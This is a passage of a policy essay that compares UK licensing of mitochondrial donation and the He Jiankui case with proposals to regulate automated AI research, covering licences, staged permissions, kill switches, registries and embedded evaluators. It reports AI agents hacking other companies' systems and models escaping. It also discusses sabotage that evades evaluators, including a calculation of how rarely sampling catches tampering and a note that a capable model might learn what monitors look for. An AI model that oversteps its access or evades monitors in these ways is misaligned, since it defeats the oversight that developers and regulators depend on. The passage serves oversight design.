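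These parts depend on one another. Without a legal ban on unlicensed activity, a regulator can only advise, and follow-up achieves little if nobody can withdraw permission afterwards. The separation between Parliament and the HFEA also matters. Parliament answered the moral question of whether Britain should allow this kind of treatment at all, and the HFEA could not extend that permission to other uses, such as treating infertility.

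Among the American AI proposals, Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act comes closest to this structure. It would create a new agency that could approve exceptions to his ban on self-improving models. According to Stan, the agency would license the training and deployment of models, focusing on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would also set standards for isolated test environments and shutdown controls, and place independent auditors inside the laboratories. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging, or knowingly deployed an unauthorized system, would face criminal penalties. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

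The main weakness of Khanna's proposal is the exception, which would apparently let the agency decide what kind of self-improvement to approve and why. That would leave the moral question to officials, whereas Parliament itself named two techniques and one purpose. The criminal penalties also leave a gap unless "deploy" covers a company's internal use, which is where AI systems do their research.

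Amodei's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as its model. Airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified its design, and the agency can ground it later. Under the proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test every AI model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive faster. The government could then block a release or reverse it. It could use this power only against those four dangers, and there would be protections against arbitrary decisions and political favoritism.

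This proposal does not legally prohibit AI-driven AI development. A company could let its models build their successors, and the government would decide only whether a successor could be released. Unlike an aircraft grounded for failing certification, an unreleased model can keep designing the next one. Amodei's November essay fills much of this gap by proposing that the government also be able to block dangerous training or internal use.

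| Part | Mitochondrial donation | Khanna's bill | Amodei's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal bar | Placing an altered embryo in a woman | Self-improving models, until approved | None on development |
| Exception | Two techniques, one purpose | Left to the agency | Not needed |
| Who decides | HFEA, for each clinic and patient | New federal agency | Government, after outside tests |
| Conditions | Serious risk of disease | Safety rules, shutdown controls, insurance | Acceptable risk in four areas, secure model weights |
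| Follow-up | Examinations up to age five | Audits | Prompt incident reports |
| Withdrawal | Suspend or revoke the licence | Not specified in the summary | Reverse the release |

The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. MeriTalk reports that the pause would last until federal safety rules existed. A new cabinet-level agency would then regulate any development that resumed. Research outside the bill's broad definitions might therefore come under a licensing system, but no agency could grant an exception for superintelligence.

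None of these is law. Khanna had shared a summary of his bill with CNBC by 28 September but had not yet introduced it. Sanders and Casar introduced theirs on 3 September. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside Amodei's June essay, but a company's draft has no standing until a member of Congress introduces it as a bill. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

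For now the federal government relies on voluntary testing. According to an article posted by Congressman Ted Lieu's office, the president asked companies in a 2 June order to have their models tested for hacking abilities and to give access up to 30 days before a wider release. Developers can decline, and tests of hacking don't address who may automate research.

### A joint committee of Congress

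Congress would first have to decide which of its members should write the law. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, proposes a committee drawn from both chambers to deal with automated AI research. It describes the threat as urgent enough for Congress to "act decisively".

Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) made a similar proposal on 7 December, calling for a bipartisan joint committee with "full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry, like the one Congress had for nuclear energy in the 1940s. No committee can pass a law on its own, but the nuclear committee had more power than most. Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946 with members from both chambers, and it could send bills to the floor of each. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency in charge of nuclear technology, had to keep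 the committee "fully and currently informed".

That arrangement handled speed and secrecy better than ordinary committees could. A small group of legislators learned the subject, saw classified material and didn't have to negotiate with a dozen rival committees. But the members became champions of nuclear power, and the commission they oversaw had to both promote and regulate the industry. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977. A revived version should probably keep the access to information and limit how long members serve.

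Two other proposals would give the new body less power. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote to the candidates for Senate majority leader on 19 November and suggested a select committee in the Senate alone, alongside the existing committees. The office also asked Democrats to consider banning recursive self-improvement. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts, like those set up after the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. A commission could bring in people who understand the technology, but Congress could ignore its report.

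All of these remained proposals, and Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating how to proceed. In the British scheme, a joint committee would do Parliament's part by defining the bar and the exception. It should not judge individual applications, because legislators who depend on a company's donations or on jobs in their districts would be poor judges of its safety evidence.

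### Can anyone write the standards yet?

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an early 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball says automated research is important enough to deserve standards for security, testing and explanation, but he opposes imposing them now. He doesn't believe government officials could design even one of them effectively, and thinks trying would probably make safety practices worse. Better AI will also change which standards are feasible and desirable. He therefore thinks the best available option is to trust the laboratories, provided somebody checks on them.

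Anthropic's experience gives Ball some support. Amodei writes that when the company gave itself fixed safety requirements, the ones that hardly mattered were likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks were missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own policy in weeks, but a legislature may need years to change a law. The Sanders–Casar bill's overbroad list of banned traits, which Reason criticized, also gives Ball some support.

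Ball's alternative is modelled on financial auditing. Public companies pay private auditors to check their books, for fees that he puts at under 0.1% of revenue on average, and a federal regulator oversees the arrangement. He wants private bodies to check, in the same way, whether AI developers keep their published safety promises. An insurer could require these checks before covering a developer, so the scheme would not need a new law. Within a day of OpenAI releasing a model in February 2026, he notes, a campaign group accused the company of breaking California's SB 53, and no trusted institution could settle the dispute.

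Verification of this kind would be useful, but an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its policy on automated research without asking whether the policy should have allowed the research. Under Ball's plan, the developer would still grant its own permission. Ball also discloses paid and unpaid connections to organizations in this field, including a small stake in an AI insurance startup. The argument still deserves consideration, but these connections are a reason to seek other people's views on who should do the checking.

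The British case is a better reply to this objection than claiming that officials know enough. Parliament didn't know enough in 2015 either. It defined a purpose and two tests of risk instead of writing technical standards, and left the HFEA to decide when the evidence was good enough. Because the HFEA didn't yet know enough, it waited 22 months instead of issuing a bad rule. An AI law could similarly bar a few defined steps and require the developer to supply the evidence for an exception.

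This doesn't fully answer Ball. The 22-month wait did serious harm to families who wanted healthy children, and a similar delay in AI could leave careful developers behind those in countries without the rule. A regulator that doesn't understand the evidence might also be misled by it and grant a licence rather than refuse one.

Both problems would shrink if the government had more expertise. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes 23 measures, including giving the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials directly. Max Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) proposes rebuilding the technical advisory office that Congress closed in 1995. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would start by measuring automation. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to a July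 statement in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked for tools to pace development. These measures are worth taking under either view, because Ball's auditors would need federal oversight too.

### Capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it supervises. Ball lists capture among the dangers of his own plan, because private verifiers might go easy on the companies that pay them, or join them in lobbying for rules that keep out new competitors. Verification might also become a box-checking exercise. A public licensing agency runs similar risks, because it would deal with perhaps five applicants, depend on them for data, and recruit from the same small group of specialists as they do.

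Aviation is an awkward precedent for supervising AI development by licence. The FAA let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software. The FAA was able to withdraw permission and grounded the aircraft for 20 months, but it did so only after the second crash.

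The HFEA takes advice from specialists, but its chair, its deputy chair and at least half of its members must be neither doctors nor scientists involved in fertility treatment or embryo research. An AI agency could copy this protection. However, the HFEA gets most of its income from fees that clinics pay, so it is not financially independent of the clinics. An AI agency could instead charge every large developer a levy set by law, so that its income wouldn't depend on pleasing any particular applicant. It could also publish its reasons and any dissenting opinions, and bar its senior staff from joining a developer for some years.

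Capture by politicians needs different protections. A president who could dismiss the agency's head at will could get a friendly company's application approved. It would help to limit the agency to four dangers, as Amodei proposes, and to give rivals and public-interest groups the right to challenge an approval in court.

### A staged permission

A developer could earn more freedom for its AI systems in steps, just as the HFEA never approved mitochondrial donation for everyone at once. The stages below are a sketch and assume that the law requires a licence for the last three.

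| Stage | What AI systems may do | What people still decide | What withdrawal can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose and run small experiments | Every training run for a successor | Nearly everything |
| 2 | Start training runs below a set total size | Larger runs, and any change to a successor's goals or safeguards | The new models, if nobody has copied them |
| 3 | Design, train and test one successor in isolation | Whether that successor may do any research | The successor, if it stayed isolated and the developer can still work without it |
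| 4 | Let each successor begin building the next | Little or nothing | Possibly nothing |

To move from one stage to the next, a developer would need evidence from its current stage. Its reviewers might have to catch sabotage that outside testers had planted, and its staff might have to explain a sample of the research without AI help. The developer could also rehearse losing its licence. The agency would order it, without warning, to stop its agents, restore an older model and continue the research for two weeks with people in charge. The agency should check this before granting more permission, because a developer that could no longer do it could not comply with a revocation.

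The agency should also limit each stage 3 permission to one successor. The permission would end when the successor is ready, and the developer would have to apply again before it could do research. The HFEA similarly approves each patient individually. If the agency is slow or overwhelmed, the research would then stop instead of continuing. The workload would be heavy. The HFEA approved 35 patients in about seven and a half years, whereas five developers that each produced a model a month would submit 60 applications a year. The agency would need AI systems to help it review them, preferably ones that none of the applicants had built.

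### When revocation comes too late

Revoking a British licence protects only future patients. If the HFEA revoked the Newcastle clinic's licence, nothing would change for the eight children already born. That is tolerable because each approval is small enough that a mistake would harm one family before anyone noticed. An AI permission can be similarly small at stages 1 and 2, but not at stage 4, where the first successor can start a chain of further successors.

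Delay is part of the problem, because officials could end up trying to shut down a very different system from the one they investigated. In Chan and colleagues' central estimates, the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Suppose an agency needs six months from the first sign of trouble to an effective order. If the sign appears at the start, quality will have doubled about one and a half times before the research stops. If it appears after three doublings, quality will have doubled nearly five more times, making the software about 27 times better than when the sign appeared.

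Copies are harder to deal with than speed. An agency can order a developer to delete a model on its own computers, but not a copy that has been stolen or has escaped. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July to preserve this power over models that developers still control. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Lieu's office, explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Lieu also wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" to order a shutdown, according to an article posted by his office.

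As written, the bill would not cover models whose weights anyone can download. The difficulty with such models is that companies can't really fix them once they are on the internet, according to another article posted by Congressman Ted Lieu's office. A licence for automated research should therefore forbid publishing the successor's weights until the agency has finished its review.

Deleting every copy might still not be enough. If the model discovered a much cheaper way to train AI, its developer's staff would remember the method, and a rival that learned the method could use it without a licence. A flawed model might also have passed its flaw to several successors before anyone noticed. The agency would then have to choose which earlier version to trust, perhaps with nobody left who understood how the later ones differed.

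By then, withdrawal may also be too disruptive to order. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces could depend on the model, and an agency that had approved it would be reluctant to switch it off on uncertain evidence. An agency should therefore treat an application for stage 4 as a request for permission it can't take back. It could refuse all such applications until the legislature had voted specifically on that step, as Parliament did before the HFEA could license any clinic.

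## Registries, reports and inspectors

A regulator can withdraw permission in time only if someone outside the laboratory knows what is happening inside it. The main attempt to give outsiders this knowledge about genome editing was a public list of trials. Proposals for AI go further, and some would place inspectors among a developer's staff.

### The WHO registry

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee in December 2018, within weeks of He Jiankui's announcement. In March 2019, the committee called for a registry of human genome editing research, and WHO launched a first version that August.

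The genome-editing registry takes all its records from an existing WHO platform, which pools records from clinical trial registries around the world, including China's and the American ClinicalTrials.gov. The registry includes the trials on that platform that edit human DNA, in body cells or in embryos. An entry therefore looks like any other trial record. It lists the sponsor, the country, the disease, the treatment, the planned number of participants, the results the researchers will measure, the stage of recruitment and the status of the ethics review.

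WHO can't compel anyone to register. Some countries require it by law for certain trials, and since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. WHO's list has gaps because the databases it draws on have gaps. American law, for example, doesn't require registration of most first-stage safety trials, which is where a new kind of gene editing would first be tested.

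The registry also leaves out laboratory research. The embryos that Egli's team edited at Columbia would not appear in it, because nobody meant to transfer them. A clinic that sold embryo editing as a treatment and never called it a trial would not appear either.

In July 2021 the committee published its final recommendations. It wanted an ethics committee to approve each trial before the registry listed it, and WHO to monitor the entries for worrying research. Funders and journals would require scientists to register before they could get grants or publish. The committee also asked for a confidential way to report research that might be illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe. WHO responded that it would convene a small expert group on the registry and bring interested parties together to design the reporting channel.

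Progress since then looks modest. The registry exists, but there is little public evidence that the confidential channel ever opened. Journals already had their registration rule before the committee met. In 2025 the three gene-therapy organizations behind the ten-year moratorium were still asking that unsanctioned work earn no academic or financial reward, which suggests that the gatekeeping was incomplete.

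When researchers register a trial, patients can find it, other scientists can question its design, and ethics committees can see what their counterparts abroad have approved. But a registry doesn't reveal work that researchers hide. He Jiankui, for example, registered his own trial only weeks before he announced it. Once registration is normal, a missing entry is a reason to ask questions, but only after somebody learns that the work exists.

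### What an AI entry would record

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making AI companies send standardized reports to governments and outside auditors. The requirement would apply to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above a set level of it. Four of the proposed indicators would make a reasonable registry entry, though a developer could mislead readers about each one.

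| Indicator | What an entry would state | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of automation | Share of research contributions that AI systems produce | Staff approve work they haven't read |
| Pace of progress | Gains in efficiency, such as reaching the same result with less computation | The developer leaves its best models out |
| Decisions to widen internal use | The procedure for approving wider use, and the high-stakes research decisions it affects | Many small changes, none of which the developer counts as a decision |
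| Incidents | What internal AI systems did against instructions | Nobody noticed |

Chan and colleagues would also ask how each company divides its research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems as researchers. These figures would improve estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Current estimates depend on counts of published authors, which poorly measure research effort at companies that publish little.

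A trial registry works best when scientists register before the first patient enrols, because they can't then quietly change what they set out to measure. An AI developer should also have to register a decision to widen internal use before acting on it. The permission list described earlier would help, since each change to it has a date and a person responsible.

### Which disclosures should be compulsory

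The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would require less. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, list five categories of useful information:

- general measures of AI ability and of what drives it;
- AI systems' skill at research tasks;
- each company's automation, including how often people review AI work and how far internal models outperform public ones;
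- how the company manages the risks, and any incidents;
- the document that sets out how its models should behave.

They want companies to publish all of this, but would legally require only the last two categories, plus protection for whistleblowers. They argue that the public interest in each company's automation is extraordinary, and that the commercial risks of publishing are manageable because leading developers probably already know most of the general science.

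That is a good case for disclosure, but it weakens the case for making disclosure voluntary. A developer whose research was speeding up fastest would have the strongest reason to say nothing, and a government would need that developer's figures most. Fist and colleagues worry about creating a regulatory apparatus that someone might misuse. Confidential reports to a government office would carry some of that risk, but much less than a power to approve research would.

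In January 2024 the United States government used the Defense Production Act, an emergency law from the Korean War, to collect information privately from AI developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalized it.

Two bills would partly fill the gap. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and a report within 72 hours of a critical safety incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would cover models that a company uses only internally. It mentions a model that "when unprompted" has shown it can materially speed up or automate AI research, so a developer could argue that its agents don't qualify because staff always prompt them.

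Mandatory incident reporting would fill a gap in current law. Fist and colleagues point out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. But even with a 72-hour deadline, a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. They cite a Reuters report whose sources said OpenAI did not notice the hacking for a week.

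### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. At least half a dozen scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans to create gene-edited babies and kept quiet, so a trusted confidential channel might have exposed him before the twins were born.

SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's work creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities, legal violations, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Both cover dangers as well as violations, so an Anthropic employee who thought a decision was reckless but within company policy could take the concern outside the company.

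Frontier developers employ thousands of people, so work there should be harder to hide than an experiment at one clinic. But if AI agents design and run the research while a handful of staff approve summaries, few people will know enough to report anything, and those few will probably have approved the work themselves. Whistleblower protection is therefore most useful before AI drives most of the research, and a government should not rely on it afterwards.

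### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside inspector who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting these evaluators and called on governments to require its competitors to do the same. He wanted the evaluators to report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained.

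Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that this access lets evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and talk directly to staff. These are large advantages when evaluating automated research, because the decision to let agents do more may appear only in a meeting or a changed software setting.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test models and safeguards. On 15 October, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which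 studies biological threats, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

METR reports mainly to the public, by publishing its assessments. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report what they find. An evaluator who discovered something alarming would therefore have no settled procedure for telling a regulator. Fist and colleagues suggest that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation place its own staff inside the companies, which would be a more direct route.

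Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators with a developer may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo, which tests models for covert scheming, wants evaluators to publish reports that try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this gets the order wrong. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She wants evaluators to form hypotheses about what might go wrong and find ways to test them, as scientists do.

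Cotra seems right about the claims companies make now. A licence could change that by requiring a precise claim, for example that reviewers catch at least 95% of the sabotage testers plant. An evaluator could then check the claim the way Apollo proposes. Somebody would still need to be free to investigate dangers the developer had not thought to make a claim about.

### Nuclear plants and banks

Chan and colleagues suggest the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, as models. Amodei also mentions bank supervisors.

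The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its rules give an inspector immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and AI companies now use almost the same phrase. The NRC's rules also forbid the plant to warn its staff that an inspector is coming. The OCC keeps teams of examiners at the largest banks, where they can read internal records and question managers.

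| Inspector | Who appoints them | Who pays | What the public sees | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident nuclear inspector | NRC | Plants, through compulsory fees | Most inspection reports | The NRC can order a shutdown |
| Bank examiner | OCC | Banks, through compulsory fees | Very little | The OCC can order changes |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's own fundraising | Reports, less Anthropic's redactions | Bad publicity |
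| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture, by agreement | Anthropic | Not settled | Not settled |

The main difference, shown in the last column, is that a resident inspector is backed by a government agency that can close the plant, whereas METR can only publish and hope that Anthropic, its customers or a legislator responds. A law could change this by requiring that evaluators' findings go to an agency with the power to stop training or internal use. Amodei's November essay proposes both embedded evaluators and that power.

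Even government inspectors miss things. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the plant. Its inspector general later found that the agency had let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection, largely to reduce the cost to the company.

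Inspectors with an employee's access still depend on employees to tell them where to look, so a company can conceal problems from them. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the results of the traders' unit out of some of its regular reports to the agency.

### Who pays, and what evaluators may publish

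Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it says pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet, would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it is both a major customer and a paid inspector.

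A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing this contract. The team doing the evaluation may have much more to lose, since its budget and managers' bonuses could depend on keeping the client happy.

METR has more distance from Anthropic. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should pay for a lot of work without Anthropic's money. But evaluators can depend on AI companies for more than money. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. He says the rules don't cover recent employment at the company under evaluation or pending job offers from it, and let an evaluator's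 donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The rules also can't deal with an evaluator's fear that a harsh report will lose it future access.

Bak-Coleman calls the resulting evaluations "clearly captured", but the loopholes alone don't establish that. In May, for example, METR published criticism of Anthropic, which gives it access, saying that the company's case about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The worry about access is still reasonable, because it applies to honest evaluators as much as to corrupt ones, and disclosure doesn't remove it. Plants and banks also pay for their inspectors, but they can't choose them or send them away. A compulsory levy would allow the same arrangement for AI, with an agency assigning evaluators and rotating them between companies.

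Publication terms have improved since the summer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company cannot veto a whole review under the embedded arrangement, but it can still require redactions.

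Such redactions removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment, although METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could speed up other AI developers. It had removed nothing from the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but they relied solely on the company's own report, while METR's deeper access gave it better evidence.

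Cotra gives three reasons to publish evidence along with conclusions. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately. Scientists with no stake in going faster could help set standards. And outsiders could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which they can't do from a verdict alone.

Anthropic has a serious reason for redacting, however. If a report explained exactly how a company had doubled its rate of progress, competitors might copy the method, and the report would have sped up the process it was meant to monitor. Evidence about safeguards carries less of this risk, so a rule could require evaluators to publish it by default. Evidence about methods for speeding up research could go unredacted to a government office and a second evaluator. The second evaluator would then say publicly whether the evidence supported the first evaluator's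 conclusions.

### What each method would miss

Self-reporting is cheap and covers the whole company, but it lets the company choose the wording. In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. The company suspected that this was too high but conceded that the true figure might be above two. The public statement wasn't false, but it left out the uncertainty that mattered most to anyone watching the threshold.

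An auditor can catch weak reasoning by reading the company's report, as METR did in May. With access to internal records, an auditor can also catch differences between the report's public and private versions, as METR did in November. But those records won't include decisions that nobody wrote down, and an audit has a cut-off date. METR's November review of the August report covered models in use on 15 July. If the developer had let its agents start their own training runs in August, the review would not have covered it.

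Embedded evaluators could learn of that change the same week. Their difficulty is volume. Take a company with 1,000 researchers and the rate of agent use that OpenAI reported for its research organization, 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. Its agents would do 5,700 days' worth of work daily. If six evaluators each read ten of those workdays closely, they would check about 1% of the total. Suppose a model tampered with the research in k separate workdays. The chance that a random 1% sample would include at least one of them is roughly

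1 − 0.99^k

That gives evaluators a 1% chance of looking at a single act of tampering. The model would have to tamper in about 70 workdays before they had an even chance of looking at one instance, and they would also have to recognize it. Evaluators can do much better by concentrating on risky actions, such as changes to a successor's safeguards, and using AI to search the rest, but a capable model might learn what they look for.

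Evaluators who spend years in one office may also come to share its assumptions, and those embedded at Anthropic can't see what a competitor is doing. It would be sensible to have embedded evaluators check the company's reports as it writes them, then bring in auditors from a different organization who have never worked at the company. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would let the auditors check the embedded evaluators' work.

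### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

None of these inspectors can enter another country without its permission. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for the steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China that it announced while hosting a state visit in September 2026. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about incidents to build confidence, and that they adopt norms for reporting early signs of an intelligence explosion.

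If American AI agents escaped and began attacking Chinese computers, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. The White House could use a hotline to explain quickly that nobody had ordered it, but it would first have to know about the escape, and no federal law yet requires developers to report one. Beijing would also have to answer the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

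Governments have made a similar promise about nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until monitors at a Swedish power plant picked up the fallout. Within months, countries agreed on a convention requiring them to notify one another of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. A government that breaks that promise risks being found out, because its neighbours' instruments can detect the radiation. An AI system secretly building its successor in a data centre would give off no comparable signal, so a hotline would carry only what each government knew and chose to share.

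## Enforcing the rule against someone who ignores it

Weeks before He Jiankui began trying to create gene-edited babies, he wrote that doing so without resolving the safety issues would be "extremely irresponsible". *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) cites the remark as a sign that people in the field widely understood the objections. He Jiankui went ahead anyway. His is still the only confirmed case of heritable genome editing in people, so it is the best evidence of what happens when somebody ignores such a rule.

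### The experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, wanted to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A small percentage of people inherit a version of this gene that lacks 32 letters of DNA, which can make them immune to the virus.

The children did not need the edit to be born free of HIV. Only their fathers had the virus, and the team washed the fathers' sperm, a standard way to avoid passing it on. The edit could help only later in life, when ordinary precautions would also work.

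From March 2017 the team recruited eight couples through a volunteer group for people with HIV. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so these couples had a strong reason to join, whatever they thought of gene editing. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* reports that the treatment, care and allowances on offer were worth $40,000. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research. According to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, it was 23 pages of very technical language and did not mention the usual alternative.

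That March, He Jiankui also submitted a hospital ethics statement. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reports that the statement cited the American academies' 2017 report as support. The project failed at least two of that report's criteria, because the couples had a reasonable alternative and the team was not correcting a harmful gene. Investigators in Guangdong province later found that He Jiankui had forged the ethics papers. The hospital denied approving anything, so a telephone call to it might have exposed him.

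His team also sent healthy people to give blood in place of the infected fathers. The South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports that the court found doctors had transferred the embryos without knowing they were edited. This exposes a weakness in drawing the legal line at embryo transfer. The transfer is easy to identify afterwards, but the doctors could not enforce the rule because they didn't know they were breaking it.

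### What happened to the children's DNA

Most of what outsiders know about the gene-edited twins, known by the pseudonyms Lulu and Nana, comes from an unpublished manuscript. MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019) printed excerpts with comments from four experts. Both twins got changes to the CCR5 gene that nobody had seen in a person before, rather than the natural 32-letter deletion. The tool altered both copies of the gene in one embryo but only one copy in the other, which would give partial protection against HIV at best.

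The team could have kept the embryos frozen while it made the same changes in laboratory cells and exposed those cells to HIV. It skipped this test, so when the pregnancy began, nobody knew whether the edits worked.

The edits also varied from cell to cell within each embryo, as Kiran Musunuru, a geneticist who read the manuscript, explains in MIT Technology Review's *We need to know what happened to CRISPR twins Lulu and Nana* (2019). Some parts of the girls' bodies may carry the intended edit, while others carry a different one or none. The team reported one unintended change elsewhere in the DNA, but it could have missed others because it tested only a few of each embryo's 200 to 300 cells, and the tested cells never became part of the children.

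Almost nothing is public about the gene edits made to the third child, who was born in 2019 to a different couple. He Jiankui has said that all three children are healthy, but no independent doctor has published an examination of them.

### The people who knew

Several American scientists and ethicists had heard about He Jiankui's plan beforehand. *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (Greely, 2019) names Matthew Porteus and Stephen Quake at Stanford, Mark DeWitt at Berkeley, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, and Michael Deem at Rice, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate. It also names the ethicists William Hurlbut and his son Ben, the critic of Asilomar. All say they discouraged the experiment. Some only suspected that it was going ahead, while a few knew of a pregnancy months before the births, but none of them told anyone who might have stopped it.

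Mello learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) reports that he objected but stayed on as an adviser to He Jiankui's company. In the reply that Newser quotes, Mello warned of the risk to the child's health and wrote, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this."

Deem's role is disputed. The news outlet STAT reported that he regularly received data from the trial, according to Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*. Deem denies this through his lawyers. Rice investigated him, and he left the university in 2020.

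A warning in April 2018 would have come too late to prevent the twins' pregnancy, but it could probably have prevented the editing of the third child, whose mother was still in early pregnancy that November.

Porteus has said that he considered telling someone but didn't know whom. In Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This* (2018), he also defends confidentiality, because scientists who can't trust one another will stop discussing unpublished work. This is a reasonable worry about ordinary research. Chen and colleagues reply that a scientist may break a promise of confidence for something more important, such as reporting fraud revealed in a private letter. They point out that scientists are already expected to report misconduct under professional codes, and argue that those who stayed silent shared some of the blame, though much less than the people who did the experiment.

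A duty to report would have helped only if somebody had the job of acting on the report. Porteus worked in California, the experiment was in Shenzhen, and there was no obvious office to handle a report. Greely favors creating such a duty, along with a body to receive reports and immunity for people who make them in good faith, but he admits that the details are difficult. A drafter would have to decide whether suspicion is enough to require a report, whether the duty covers unethical but legal work, and who would separate serious warnings from rivals' grudges. The World Health Organization proposed a reporting channel to give such reports a place to go.

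### Hong Kong and the verdict

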